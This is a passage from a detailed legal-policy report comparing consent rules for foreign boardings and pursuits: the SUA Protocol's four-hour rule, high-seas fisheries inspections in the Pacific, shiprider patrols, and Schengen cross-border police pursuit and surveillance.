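The adopted text looks like a compromise between speed and control. The United States got a standard procedure and a way for willing states to consent in advance. States that distrusted the idea could join without accepting either form of advance consent. But neither option gives states the choice of partner that the organizations demanded. Paragraph 5 provides no way to limit a notification to particular countries, so a state that files one apparently accepts boardings by every other member.

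This may explain why the United States declined to use the options it had helped to create. In 2007 the State Department told the Senate, without giving a reason, that the country would file neither notification. But the United States accepted a four-hour rule for its ships under the Caribbean drug agreement, which has 11 members, so it can't object to the principle in all circumstances. Under the SUA Protocol, the same concession would now apply to more than 50 countries, including Cuba.

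A government also gets nothing in return for filing, because its own officers still need express authorization to board other states' ships. In a bilateral negotiation, each side can make its consent depend on the other's, but under the Protocol a state would have to file first and hope that others followed.

### The claim that the rule is automatic

Hamid and Win (2012) are much more critical in *Assessing the Viability of the 2005 Protocol to the Convention*. In their abstract, they say that Article 8bis authorizes a boarding when the flag state fails to respond within four hours, and that this conflicts with the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. They blame this conflict for the protocol's small membership, then 22, and recommend revising the protocol.

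The argument depends on the abstract leaving out the opt-in. A state gives up nothing by staying silent unless it has filed a notification, in which case it has consented to the consequences of silence and can withdraw that consent. The law of the sea expressly allows exceptions by treaty, so even a compulsory four-hour rule would have been lawful between states that agreed to it.

Their explanation for the low membership is more plausible, since a government may decline to join a treaty that its advisers have misunderstood. Beckman also reports that many states feared the protocol would let powerful countries interfere with commercial shipping. His other two reasons are that IMO treaties are usually handled by transport ministries, whose delegates are rarely security experts, and that the threat of terrorism against ships had receded by the time the IMO debated the protocol.

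Membership has since more than doubled without any change to Article 8bis, which suggests that the article was not a decisive obstacle for every state. Hamid and Win also wrote, correctly, that most members were not major maritime countries, but their list included Panama and the Marshall Islands, two of the world's most important flag states.

### Who has joined

The protocol took effect on 28 July 2010, 90 days after Nauru became the twelfth state to join. Switzerland and Liechtenstein, both landlocked, had already joined. The United States signed in 2006 but did not ratify until August 2015.

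The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* lists 54 parties. Australia, Italy and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified. Beckman's lecture gives 55 parties as of July 2025. The difference could be due to a recent accession missing from the database or an error in the lecture. By either count, the protocol has about a third as many parties as the 1988 convention, which has 167.

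Beckman also says at one point that no Asian state is a party, but the database lists Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Later in the lecture, he more precisely criticizes the states of South, Southeast and East Asia for failing to ratify, and the database lists none from those regions. This gap is large because it includes China, Japan and Singapore, as well as North Korea, the source of the So San's missiles.

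Only five of the eleven states that signed weapons-boarding agreements with the United States have joined the 2005 SUA Protocol: Antigua and Barbuda, Cyprus, the Marshall Islands, Panama, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Liberia, the first to sign such an agreement, has not joined. The protocol therefore gives the French or Norwegian navy an agreed procedure for boarding Panamanian ships but not Liberian ones. It matters less to the United States for ships from these eleven states, because the United States can still use its bilateral agreements, which are often faster.

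Barbados and Jamaica have both joined the 2005 Protocol, although they stayed out of the Caribbean drug agreement. The default rule would suit them, since it lets them decide each case. But only Iraq, Barbados and Cyprus have joined since the beginning of 2021.

### Declarations and Denmark's limited consent

The database includes declarations from nine parties, and none grants advance consent under paragraph 5. Several concern national laws that exempt people from punishment for sheltering a fugitive relative. The absence of advance consent is some evidence, though not proof, that opting in is rare, because the Dutch government's entry for the Caribbean drug agreement does include members' choices about boarding. States send their SUA notifications to the IMO, may do so years after joining, and can withdraw them at any time. An officer planning a boarding would need the IMO's current records,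 since a general list could be incomplete or out of date.

Denmark declared in 2018 that if its authorities authorize a boarding, it promises only to "abstain from pleading infringement of Danish sovereignty". Denmark also declared that its authorities have no power to let another state take legal action in its name.

Denmark distinguishes between giving up its right to object to a boarding and giving another state its enforcement powers. If it allows a Spanish patrol ship to search a Danish freighter, it can't later protest that the boarding violated its rights. But the Spanish officers don't gain the powers of Danish police. They still need authority under Spanish law for whatever they do, including the search itself, and Denmark's permission doesn't supply it.

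Under a shiprider arrangement, by contrast, an officer of the consenting state is present to enforce that state's law. Under Article 8bis, no such officer is present unless the flag state joins the boarding. Paragraph 14 requires each party to ensure that its own officials, and foreign officials "acting on its behalf", have the necessary powers. Denmark seems to have wanted to make clear that it would not appoint foreign officials to act for it. Its declaration also excludes Greenland and the Faroe Islands until further notice.

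### No known boardings

There seems to be no public record of a boarding under Article 8bis, whether with express authorization or after four hours without a reply. Beckman's lecture, given 16 years after the protocol took effect, discusses the procedure at length without mentioning one. He reports that even the Houthi attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea did not revive interest in the protocol. He expects more states to ratify it if there is an incident involving weapons of mass destruction at sea, because IMO law is often "disaster driven".

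A state that boards a ship must report the results to the flag state, but Article 8bis doesn't require either government to publish them. A boarding could therefore have taken place without becoming public, especially if the search found nothing and the owner accepted compensation.

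## Standing permission to inspect fishing vessels

States inspect one another's fishing vessels on the high seas every year, whereas no boarding under the SUA Protocol has become public. Fisheries inspectors don't ask the flag state for permission each time, because it gave standing authorization when it joined a treaty or a regional fisheries body.

Tuna and some other fish swim in and out of national waters. A country that limits its own catch gains little if other fleets keep fishing, so governments set joint limits through regional organizations and inspect each other's boats.

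### What the Fish Stocks Agreement allows

Articles 21 and 22 of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement set the rules for these inspections. A party that belongs to a regional fisheries organization may send inspectors aboard any other party's fishing vessels on the high seas in the organization's area. The flag state need not be a member of the organization, so a government that joins the treaty may have to accept inspections under fishing rules it did not help write.

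The inspectors don't need to suspect anything to board, unlike a team looking for drugs or weapons. They must arrive in a clearly marked government vessel, show the captain their credentials and a copy of the fishing rules, and notify the flag state when they board. They may check the licence, gear, records and fish. The captain can call the flag state throughout and have objections written into the report.

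If the inspectors find no evidence of a serious violation, they must leave promptly. Serious violations include fishing without a licence, fishing in a closed area or beyond a quota, using banned gear, seriously misreporting the catch and hiding the boat's identity.

Suppose Canadian inspectors have clear grounds to believe that a Japanese boat has used banned gear.

1. The inspectors secure the evidence, and Canada promptly notifies Japan.
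2. Japan has three working days from receiving the notice to respond, unless the regional organization has set a different period. It must either investigate the case itself or authorize Canada to do so.
3. If Japan investigates, it must do so without delay, punish the violation if the evidence warrants it, and tell Canada the result. If Canada investigates, it reports to Japan, which then takes action or specifies what action Canada may take.
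4. If Japan doesn't respond, or doesn't take the action required of it, the inspectors may stay on board and gather more evidence. They may also require the captain to help, where appropriate by taking the boat to the nearest suitable port. Canada must immediately tell Japan which port.
5. Japan can take the case back at any time. If it asks for the boat, Canada must release it and hand over what the investigation has found.

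A flag state that ignores a notice therefore risks more under the Fish Stocks Agreement than under the SUA Protocol, where failing to reply can at most lead to a search. The Agreement allows the search without a reply, and if the flag state doesn't respond, the boat can be taken to a foreign port. Canada would still need Japan's authorization to impose a penalty for what the boat did on the high seas.

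The agreement is less clear about whether inspectors may stay aboard during the three working days the flag state has to respond. Article 22 implies that inspectors who find evidence of a serious violation need not leave at once, but Article 21 expressly lets them stay only after the flag state has failed to respond or act. If the notice reaches Tokyo on a Friday, Japan has until Wednesday, and a boat doing 10 knots could be 1,200 nautical miles away by then. That delay would make the procedure useless against a smuggler, but a licensed fishing boat has more to lose by disappearing, and its flag state can still punish it months later.

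If the captain refuses to let the inspectors aboard, the flag state must order the captain to accept them, unless safety at sea requires a delay. If the captain still refuses, the flag state must suspend the boat's permission to fish and order it back to port. Inspectors may use reasonable force if someone obstructs them, but the agreement's specific remedy for a refusal is action by the flag state.

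An inspecting state must pay for damage if it acts unlawfully or goes further than the available information justified. An owner who loses half a day's fishing to a proper inspection that finds nothing gets no compensation. The SUA Protocol's compensation terms are more generous to an innocent shipowner, but boardings under it are based on suspicion of an offence.

### How the Pacific commission prepares an inspection

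The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which regulates fishing for tuna and other migratory species, adopted its own boarding procedures in 2006. Korea's *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) reprints them. A version amended to allow for a future electronic monitoring programme took effect in February 2026.

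Every member must ensure that its boats accept inspection, even if it has not joined the Fish Stocks Agreement. Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. The procedures apply between Taiwan and another government once that government has notified the commission. This arrangement avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

Before a patrol ship can inspect fishing boats, its government must give the commission the ship's photograph, registration number and radio call sign, and confirm that the crew has trained for boardings. It must also name the authorities that employ the inspectors and confirm that the inspectors are trained. The commission's executive director checks these details and sends the register to all members, which must make sure it reaches their fishing boats in the area. Boardings may begin 60 days after the register goes out, according to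 WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection*. Members also name the office that inspectors should notify about each boat.

This preparation addresses much of the fear shipowners and unions raised during the SUA negotiations that captains would mistake a lawful boarding party for pirates. A fishing captain in the Pacific can look for the commission's inspection flag and check the patrol ship against a list.

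Before boarding, the patrol ship must try to contact the fishing vessel by radio, and the patrol ship's authorities must begin notifying the fishing vessel's authorities. The patrol ship doesn't have to wait for an answer. The inspectors carry approved identity cards and can use a questionnaire in several languages. They must finish within four hours unless they find evidence of a serious violation.

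If they do find such evidence, the flag state has the same choice, and the same three working days to respond, as under the Fish Stocks Agreement. But the Pacific procedures don't specify what happens if the flag state doesn't respond, and they omit the power to take the boat to port. An inspecting state could argue that the power still applies between parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement, because that treaty requires regional procedures to be consistent with it. A cautious inspector would probably want the flag state's permission anyway.

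### Inspections, violations and refusals

WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026) records 134 inspections in the commission's area in 2025. They involved 99 vessels, including 92 longliners, which trail long lines of baited hooks. The number of boardings may be lower, because the total can include cases where inspectors questioned a crew without going aboard.

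The report lists 169 inspections for 2018 and 157 for 2019, before the pandemic. But the previous edition, WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspection (HSBI) Scheme* (2025), listed only 123 and 112 for the same years, so the trend is uncertain.

The 2026 edition covers 1,510 inspections since 2008. Inspectors noted infringements in 518 of them and serious infringements in another 133, so about 43 percent found something wrong. Between the two editions, the cumulative totals grew by 97 inspections, of which 38 found infringements and six found serious ones. That suggests a similar recent rate. Neither edition gives a separate count of violations for the latest year, and the increase can't be treated as a figure for 2025 because the editions cover different periods and the commission has revised some older counts.

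Many of the problems inspectors find are mundane, such as boats that lack proper lines for scaring seabirds from the hooks or tools for unhooking turtles, and catches that the crew seems to have under-reported. Flag states can be slow to deal with the resulting cases. Of the alleged infringements from 2021 to 2025, 59 were still under investigation and 39 remained new cases awaiting an update.

The annual reports don't give the number of refusals either. WCPFC's *HSBI event cancelled or boarding refused* explains that the commission's online system has a separate status for them, so the commission could presumably publish a total. Under the Pacific procedures, an unjustified refusal is itself a serious violation.

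Some captains refuse inspection. HSToday, a US security news site, describes a fleet in which three boats were carrying 450 shark fins and others would not let the boarding team on. In August 2022 the US cutter James tried to inspect Chinese squid boats near the Galápagos, under a different Pacific fisheries body. Three of them sped away, and one turned towards the cutter, which had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision, according to *The real squid game* (2022), an Associated Press story carried in Fortune.

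Inspections happen regularly in the North Pacific too. Members of the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC) reported 66 in 2025. Inspectors boarded the vessel in 65 of them and did the other by radio because of bad weather (NPFC's *HSBI Overview* (2026)).

Inspections are spread very unevenly among countries. In the western and central Pacific, 17 members have notified the commission that they intend to inspect boats, but only nine appear in the results since 2008. The United States and France carried out about three-quarters of the inspections, and about three-quarters of the inspected boats were from China or Taiwan. Inspectors checked American boats three times in that period.

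Fleet size explains only part of this. In 2024, inspectors checked 33 of the 358 Chinese boats that fished in the area but only one of 381 Japanese boats. The procedures forbid discrimination, and these numbers don't prove that it occurred, because inspectors may give priority to boats they suspect or boats without an observer. Some of the Japanese boats may also have stayed in national waters, where the scheme doesn't apply.

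### Shipriders in Pacific fishing zones

A coastal state may board and inspect foreign boats in its exclusive economic zone to enforce its fishing rules, but many Pacific island states have far more water than they can patrol. Vanuatu, for example, has 80 islands and only one vessel on the inspection register of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission. Shiprider agreements allow officers from these states to work from American cutters.

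In February 2024 Vanuatu began joint patrols with the US Coast Guard, as described in SeafoodSource's *6 Chinese distant-water vessels boarded by joint US-Vanuatu patrol*. Vanuatu police aboard the cutter Harriet Lane inspected Chinese fishing boats and found that six had broken Vanuatu's law. A police spokesperson said the crews had not properly recorded their catch. A fisheries officer said the Chinese companies that owned the boats would receive penalty notices.

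The Chinese embassy replied that the boats had Vanuatu permits and were fishing legally (The Standard's *Vanuatu police aided by US Coast Guard say Chinese vessels violated fishing*). A boat with a permit can still keep a false logbook, so this reply doesn't answer the charge.

In April China's ambassador to New Zealand, Wang Xiaolong, objected more broadly. According to PINA, a Pacific news service, he wrote that shiprider agreements did not bind China's fishing fleet and that China was "not obliged to accept the law enforcement of countries other than coastal states" in those states' economic zones. Rear Admiral Michael Day of the US Coast Guard answered that the boardings were legal and took place "at the behest of those host nations".

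Wang is right that an agreement between Vanuatu and the United States can't bind China. But Vanuatu doesn't need China's consent to inspect boats in its own zone. The dispute is about whether Vanuatu may use an American ship and crew to do it. If a Vanuatu officer decides on the inspection and the Americans only help, it is hard to see what right China has lost. The objection would be stronger if Americans had boarded with no Vanuatu officer present. *Assisting Pacific Island Nations Is Sweet Spot for Coast Guard* (USNI News, 2024) reports that Admiral Linda Fagan, then head of the Coast Guard, described Vanuatu officers "supported by" her crew. She had an interest in describing it that way, but The Japan Times (2024) also reports that local police did the inspecting.

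The host's consent can be less secure than the legal argument. In 2023 Vanuatu, whose largest foreign creditor is China, refused port access to a US Coast Guard ship on a fishing patrol. Still, the arrangement extends well beyond Vanuatu. The Harriet Lane's commander attributed 23 boardings to agreements with Samoa, Fiji, Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea (South China Morning Post's *US coastguard rejects China claim it illegally boarded Chinese fishing boats*). In July 2025 three officers from the Marshall Islands sailed on the cutter Stratton and took part in two more boardings, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. These found no violations at first, but possible problems with the catch came up later.

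### Why governments may accept routine inspection more easily

In 2024, the year of Wang's protest, China notified WCPFC it intended to inspect foreign boats itself. It now has 26 vessels on the register, but the commission's results include no Chinese inspections. China evidently doesn't object to all foreign inspection of fishing boats. Why might a government accept these inspections more readily than a search for weapons?

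The best-documented difference is that fishing inspectors have limited powers. In the Pacific they normally have four hours to complete an inspection, and they send any evidence to the flag state for action. The US weapons agreement with Mongolia, by contrast, lets a team that finds evidence detain the ship. Barbados and Jamaica bargained hard to limit what American drug patrols could do, which suggests governments care about these limits. But the Fish Stocks Agreement's power to take a boat to port goes further than anything the SUA Protocol allows when a flag state doesn't answer a request, so limited powers can't be the whole explanation.

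There is good evidence that inspections are frequent, but not that this makes governments more willing to accept them. Frequent inspections might have this effect, because each uneventful visit shows a flag state that the inspectors leave when they should. It is just as possible that inspections are frequent because flag states had already accepted them.

The claim that the stakes are low rests on reasoning rather than evidence. A missing seabird line causes little embarrassment. An inspection that requires no suspicion accuses nobody, whereas a search for missile parts does and may offend the government that ordered the parts. But a fishing inspection can become dangerous, as it did when the squid boat turned towards the James, and a suspended licence may ruin an owner.

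Governments may accept inspection because they share the benefit of healthy fish stocks. The logic is sound, but nobody seems to have tested it. The Fish Stocks Agreement also contains a more direct incentive. Article 8 limits access to a regulated fishery to states that join the regional organization or agree to apply its rules, so accepting inspection is a condition of fishing there. The weapons agreements have no equivalent, so Panama could have refused to sign one and kept its shipping register.

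## Police pursuit and surveillance across Schengen borders

European governments let foreign police cross their land borders as part of a bargain, much as fishing states accept inspectors in return for access to fish. In 1985 Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed at Schengen, in Luxembourg, to abolish checks at their common borders. Police chasing a robber would still have had to stop at the border, even though the robber could drive across freely. In June 1990 the five governments signed a second treaty that lets the police follow, the *Convention implementing the Schengen Agreement* (published in the Official Journal in 2000). By 2021 the Schengen area had grown to 26 countries with more than 420 million people, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation on operational police cooperation* (2021).

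Article 41 of the Schengen convention covers hot pursuit, in which the person knows officers are chasing them, and Article 40 covers secret surveillance. If the host state does not respond, officers may continue a pursuit but must stop surveillance after five hours.

### When officers may cross

Suppose two men rob a jeweller in Aachen, a German city a few kilometres from Belgium, and a police patrol sees them drive off.

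Article 41 applies because the officers are chasing people caught in the act. It also covers escaped prisoners, whether they were awaiting trial or serving a sentence. It doesn't cover a detective who happens to spot a man wanted for last month's robbery.

The offence must also be serious, under whichever of two definitions the host state has chosen. The first is a list of 14 kinds of offence, including murder, rape, arson, aggravated robbery, kidnapping, drug trafficking and leaving the scene of an accident that killed or seriously injured someone. The second is any extraditable offence, meaning one for which a state could send a suspect abroad for trial.

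The officers don't need prior permission if the matter is particularly urgent and either they can't notify the Belgian authorities before entering or the Belgian police can't get there in time to take over. The last condition resembles the one for American ships in Guyana's agreement with the United States.

The German officers must contact the Belgian authorities by the time they cross the border, but they don't have to wait for an answer. If the Belgians tell them to stop, they must stop at once, and the convention doesn't require the Belgians to give a reason. If the officers ask for help, the local police must challenge the robbers to identify or arrest them.

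This is standing authorization that the host state can veto. The convention does not cover what happens if the pursuing officers call and no one answers. The officers have arguably met their duty by trying, but the host state cannot end a chase it doesn't know about. In 2008 Belgium reduced this risk by listing eleven local offices to call, with separate numbers for nights and weekends. A patrol from Aachen, for example, would have called the office in Eupen.

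Once across, the officers work under tight restrictions:

- They must obey Belgian law and any instructions from the local police.
- They may cross only a land border, so Article 41 doesn't cover a chase by speedboat across a lake.
- They may not enter homes or other places closed to the public. If a robber runs into a locked warehouse, they have to wait outside for the Belgian police.
- They must be easy to recognize, by a uniform, an armband or fittings on their car. Plain clothes in an unmarked car are forbidden unless the officers use one of these other signs.
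- They may carry their service weapons but use them only in legitimate self-defence. Shooting out the tyres of a fleeing car would not normally qualify, although the US Coast Guard does the equivalent to speedboats.

The definition of a service weapon depends on the host state. Under Belgium's entry in the Council of the European Union's *Manual on cross-border operations* (2014), a foreign officer may carry a handgun, a short truncheon and a small spray. If a patrol has a submachine gun in the car because it didn't expect to cross the border, the officers may not carry it on their person or use it in Belgium.

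After every pursuit, the officers must appear in person before the local authorities and report what they did, even if the suspects got away. They must remain available until the authorities have clarified the circumstances. Local officials can therefore question them while their memories are fresh.

### Different terms for different neighbours

Article 41 leaves three more choices to the host. The host can limit how far or how long a pursuit may continue, or set no limit. It can let the pursuing officers detain the suspect until local police arrive, or forbid this. It can also make different choices for each country it borders.

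Each state made these choices in a declaration when it signed. Article 41 lets a state replace its declaration later, but only with one that doesn't restrict the scope of the first. The state can still stop individual pursuits, but being unable to tighten its general terms presumably made some governments cautious about what they offered at the start. By contrast, a government that accepts the four-hour rule in the SUA Protocol can withdraw its acceptance at any time.

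The table shows some of the terms. The Belgian and Danish terms come from the national fact sheets in the Council of the European Union's *Schengen police cooperation handbook* (2008), and these countries may since have agreed to wider ones. The French terms come from the European Judicial Network, which connects judicial authorities across the EU. The network last reviewed them in April 2022.

| Host | Police coming from | Offences | Limit on pursuit | Power to detain |
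|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | France | The convention's list | None | None |
| Belgium | Germany | Extraditable offences | None | For 30 minutes after crossing |
| Belgium | Luxembourg, Netherlands | Extraditable offences with a maximum penalty of at least six months | None | Within 10 km of the border |
| Denmark | Germany | The convention's list | 25 km | None |
| Denmark | Sweden, beyond the Øresund link | Extraditable offences | 25 km from the end of the link | None |
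| France | Belgium, Germany | A French list of serious offences | None | Only to hand the suspect over |
| France | Luxembourg | A French list of serious offences | 10 km | Only to hand the suspect over |

The Belgian fact sheet actually refers to a right "to stop and question", which is apparently a translation of the convention's power to detain.

Belgium limits German officers' power to detain a suspect by time and Dutch officers' power by distance. German officers may detain a suspect up to half an hour after crossing the border, and a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in that time. Dutch officers may detain him only within 10 kilometres of the border, which the same car covers in five minutes, so they have much less room in a motorway chase. But if the suspect abandons the car 2 kilometres inside Belgium and hides in a wood, Dutch officers may detain him there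 whenever they find him, while German officers must still find him within the half hour.

Denmark sets different terms for Swedish police pursuits even along a single road. On the Øresund link, the bridge and tunnel between Denmark and Sweden, Swedish police may pursue and detain anyone for an offence subject to public prosecution in both countries. Once the road reaches Denmark proper, where a suspect has more exits to choose from, they may follow him but not detain him.

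Belgian law provides a partial way around the ban on detention. Any citizen may arrest someone who commits an offence in Belgium for which the law prescribes arrest, and foreign officers have the same right. French police following a robber can't arrest him for the robbery in France, but they can if he commits a sufficiently serious new offence in Belgium, which could be a driving offence during the chase. Denmark has a similar rule.

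### A chase across two borders

Suppose the Aachen robbers cross into Belgium at 15:00 and head for France through Liège and Mons. The route is about 200 kilometres, and they average 120 kilometres an hour.

The German officers call the Belgian police as they cross. Until 15:30 they may stop and detain the robbers, but only if the Belgian police haven't told the officers to end the pursuit and can't intervene quickly enough.

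At 15:30 the robbers are 60 kilometres inside Belgium. From then on, the German police may follow them as far as they like but can't detain them. If the getaway car runs out of petrol at 15:45, the officers can pull up behind it and ask the Belgian police to make the arrest, but if the robbers leave on foot, the officers can only follow them.

At about 16:40 the car reaches France. It isn't clear that Article 41 lets the German officers cross a second border. The article covers officers who are pursuing someone "in their country" and continue into "the territory of another Contracting Party". The pursuit began in Germany and France is another party, but the officers are now coming from Belgium. In a 2022 recommendation, the EU's governments defined cross-border pursuit as one that continues through "one or more other Member States". That shows what they wanted pursuit to include, but a recommendation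 can't change the convention.

The safer course would be for the Belgian police to take over before the border and enter France under their own right of pursuit. They would then have to show that they were chasing people caught in the act, although they never saw the robbery. The French definition may help them, because it extends to someone found soon after the offence with objects that suggest involvement, and a bag of stolen watches should qualify.

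If the French allow the German officers to continue, the local public prosecutor decides whether the pursuit goes on. France has set no distance limit for police from Germany, but the European Judicial Network says a pursuit should not normally last more than a few hours. Under French law, only the French authorities may arrest a suspect, but foreign officers may apprehend him in order to hand him over. The Germans, who had no power to detain the robbers during their last 70 minutes in Belgium, therefore regain a limited power to detain them in France.

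The German officers may search the robbers for weapons, handcuff them during the transfer and seize what they are carrying. The French police then make the arrest and may hold the robbers for questioning. If the robbers are not French, the police must release them within six hours, not counting the hours between midnight and 9:00, unless a request has arrived for their provisional arrest with a view to extradition. Germany therefore has until 23:00 to send the request after an arrest at 17:00, or until 13:00 the next day after an arrest at 22:00. If the robbers are French, the German officers can instead make a complaint so that France can prosecute the robbers.

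If the crime were a large fraud instead of an armed robbery, the German officers could still cross into Belgium, which lets German police pursue suspects for any extraditable offence. They would have to stop at the border with France, because fraud isn't on the French list.

Pursuit rules vary so much between Schengen borders that few officers could work them out while driving. The European Commission found that police in some smaller or landlocked countries had to follow as many as seven sets of rules. In its example of a country with three neighbours, one neighbour allows pursuit for 5 kilometres with no right to stop the suspect, another for 10 kilometres without certain weapons, and the third for one hour. Because of these differences, some governments tell their police always to abandon a chase at the border, although the law would let them continue. According to the Commission, criminals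 know this and escape "almost systematically".

The Commission made that last claim in a footnote, without figures, while arguing for reform. But the instruction to give up is believable, since a cautious police chief could well prefer to lose a suspect at the border than risk a diplomatic complaint because a patrol went a kilometre too far.

### Surveillance and the five-hour limit

Police normally need express authorization to continue surveillance in another Schengen country. Under Article 40, they must be investigating an extraditable offence, and their government must send a request in advance to an authority the host has named. The host can attach conditions or insist that its own officers take over.

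Article 40 also has an urgent procedure, because a suspect may head for the border without warning. It covers fewer offences than the ordinary procedure. Its list was originally the same as the one for pursuit, except that it omitted leaving the scene of an accident.

Suppose Belgian detectives are watching a drug dealer in Tournai who unexpectedly drives into France. They may follow him, but while still watching him they must immediately tell the French authority that they have crossed and submit a proper request explaining why they couldn't wait for authorization. They must stop as soon as France tells them to. If France authorizes the surveillance, they may continue under the conditions it sets.

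The Schengen convention requires police to end cross-border surveillance, "where authorisation has not been obtained, five hours after the border was crossed". Officers who enter France at 20:00 must therefore stop at 01:00 if France hasn't answered. The default is the opposite under the US agreement with Liberia, which lets the United States board a ship if it gets no reply within two hours.

The wording avoids several problems in the maritime agreements. The five hours start when the detectives cross the border, which they can record themselves, so the time limit doesn't depend on an acknowledgement as it does under the SUA Protocol. A holding reply such as "we are still checking" causes no confusion either, because it is not authorization. The detectives also have a good reason to send the request quickly, because the five hours include the time they spend preparing it. If they take an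 hour, France has only four hours left to answer.

However, the detectives may continue for the first five hours even if the host state hasn't replied. At 100 kilometres an hour, they could follow the dealer for 500 kilometres in that time. The convention in effect gives them a short standing authorization, which expires unless the host expressly extends it. The acting state can therefore respond to an emergency at once, but the host decides whether a longer operation may go ahead.

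The host risks fairly little during those five hours. The detectives may not challenge or arrest the dealer, or enter homes or other places closed to the public. They may carry service weapons unless the host decides otherwise, but may use them only in self-defence. Unlike officers in a pursuit, they need not be recognizable as police, since the surveillance depends on their going unnoticed, but they must be able to prove who they are. They must report on the operation afterwards.

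The convention doesn't give a reason for ending surveillance, but not a pursuit, when the host state doesn't reply. The difference may be that most chases end quickly and a police car with its siren on is hard for the local authorities to overlook, while secret surveillance can go on for days. Without a time limit, a foreign team could stay indefinitely because an office had mislaid its request. The drafters may also have thought that less would be lost by stopping surveillance than by stopping a pursuit. If the local police take over before the deadline, the investigation continues, although a suspect who is on the move when the time runs out may disappear.

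The rule is less convenient when a suspect crosses a second border. If the dealer drives on from France into Spain, the detectives have to notify another authority and send another request, and the five hours presumably start again. The European Commission's *Assessment of the effect given by the Member States to Council Recommendation* (2025) reports that practitioners still found it most difficult to follow suspects across several borders.

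*Council Decision 2003/725/JHA* widened Article 40 in October 2003. Police may now also follow someone who isn't a suspect but could lead them to one, such as a fugitive's brother. The decision also lengthened the list of offences for urgent surveillance. But it did not change the paragraph containing the urgent procedure, so police apparently still need permission in advance to follow the brother. Statewatch's *Schengen cross-border surveillance provisions* records that France first proposed changes in September 2000, so this fairly modest change to the binding rules took three years.

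### Crimes and damage by visiting officers

Article 42 treats visiting officers as officers of the host state for offences committed by or against them. If a robber shoots at a German policeman in Liège, Belgian law treats this as an attack on a Belgian policeman. If the German policeman shoots someone without justification, Belgian law treats him as it would a Belgian officer who did the same.

Article 42 covers the foreign officer's criminal responsibility and protection. It doesn't give him a Belgian officer's powers, and what he may do still depends on Articles 40 and 41. Denmark made a related distinction in its declaration on the SUA Protocol.

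Article 43 gives people whose property is damaged a much simpler remedy than the maritime agreements do. It would apply, for example, if a German patrol car hit a parked van in Liège.

1. The owner claims from Belgium, under the rules that would apply if a Belgian police car had hit the van.
2. Belgium pays whatever it would owe for damage by its own officers.
3. Germany reimburses Belgium in full.

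The van's owner does not have to deal with a German agency or prove what German law requires. The Schengen rule is easier for the victim than the one in the Barbados drug agreement, but the state whose officers caused the damage still pays for it, which gives that state a reason to train them well.

Each government bears some of its own losses. If a German patrol hits a Belgian police car, Belgium generally can't ask Germany to pay for the damage.

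A victim's right to compensation depends on the host state's law. If Belgium owed nothing for a certain kind of damage by its own police, the victim would also get nothing when German police caused it, though Belgian voters can at least change that law.

### The 2022 recommendation

In June 2022 the EU's governments agreed on a list of improvements in the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation (EU) 2022/915* (2022). The Council is the body in which ministers of the member states decide together. They acknowledged that limits set by some states "create obstacles" to pursuit and surveillance, and recommended removing many of them:

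- States should allow pursuit for all extraditable offences and for a list of 32 named crimes. Where national law permits, they should also allow it when someone evades a police check.
- A pursuit should be able to continue without any limit on distance or time until local officers arrive.
- Officers should be able to pursue suspects across river, lake and air borders as well as land borders.
- They should be able to use their weapons to defend other people, where the host's law allows it, as well as themselves.
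- Each state should have an authority that can handle surveillance requests at any hour.

The ministers were more cautious about detention, recommending only that states "consider" letting foreign officers stop and provisionally hold a suspect, with force if needed. This does not remove the difference that mattered most in the Aachen chase. A government can adopt every firm recommendation on pursuit and still bar foreign officers from detaining a suspect.

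The European Commission had also found that some police radios stopped working at the border because countries used incompatible secure equipment. Officers could then reach neither their own headquarters nor the police in the country they were entering, whom Article 41 requires them to contact as they cross. In Article 44 of the 1990 convention, governments had promised to install telephone, radio and telex links for this purpose. More than thirty years later, the ministers were still recommending communications that work across borders.

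None of these recommendations is binding. Binding law would have required the member states to agree unanimously, and the Commission considered it "premature" because sending armed police into another country touches the core of that country's sovereignty and can raise constitutional problems. Jamaica's prime minister had made much the same objection to American patrols in the 1990s. European governments still guard the power to arrest people on their own territory, even though they share a parliament and a court, and most of them share a currency.

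### Missing figures and recent changes

No public total of pursuits across Schengen borders appears to exist for any year. The Council of the European Union's *Schengen police cooperation handbook* contains a standard form for evaluating the results of a pursuit, so the police have had a way to record them. In 2022 the Council recommended that each state report annually how many pursuits its officers had carried out and in which countries.

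The number of cross-border pursuits would help to show whether the differences between national rules matter much in practice. A low total could result from restrictive declarations, orders to stop the pursuit, or few suspects fleeing abroad. Comparing borders with generous and restrictive terms might show which explanation is right. It would also help to know how many suspects got away, which the recommended statistics don't include.

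The Commission's assessment of the recommendation, published in January 2025, had to rely mainly on governments' own reports. Only 13 member states contributed to the Council's survey of progress, and only eight of them answered more than half of the questions. All 27 member states and the four associated countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) returned a separate Commission questionnaire and answered most of it. Questions about pursuit and surveillance made up 31 percent of the unanswered questions, the largest share of any topic.

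The European Commission concluded that the rules still "vary greatly". Some states had lifted every restriction on pursuit and surveillance by foreign police, provided the operation had begun on valid grounds in the officers' own country. Others still relied on older, more restrictive agreements. Police who had worked with their neighbours found the effort worthwhile, although they had a lot to learn at first. Their opinion deserves some weight because they do the work, but people who take part in workshops on cooperation probably favour it more than most officers do.

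The EU also offered €9 million for projects to carry out the recommendation, and applicants from nine countries asked for €19 million. This suggests money is part of the problem. A government can change its declaration for free, but it has to pay for compatible radios and language courses.

The ministers had left open the possibility of binding law if the assessment showed a need, but none appears to have replaced Articles 40 and 41. The European Judicial Network's entry for Poland, last reviewed in April 2026, still lists Article 41 and Poland's agreements with Germany, Lithuania and Slovakia as the legal basis for pursuit.

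## Emergency measures when there is no suspect

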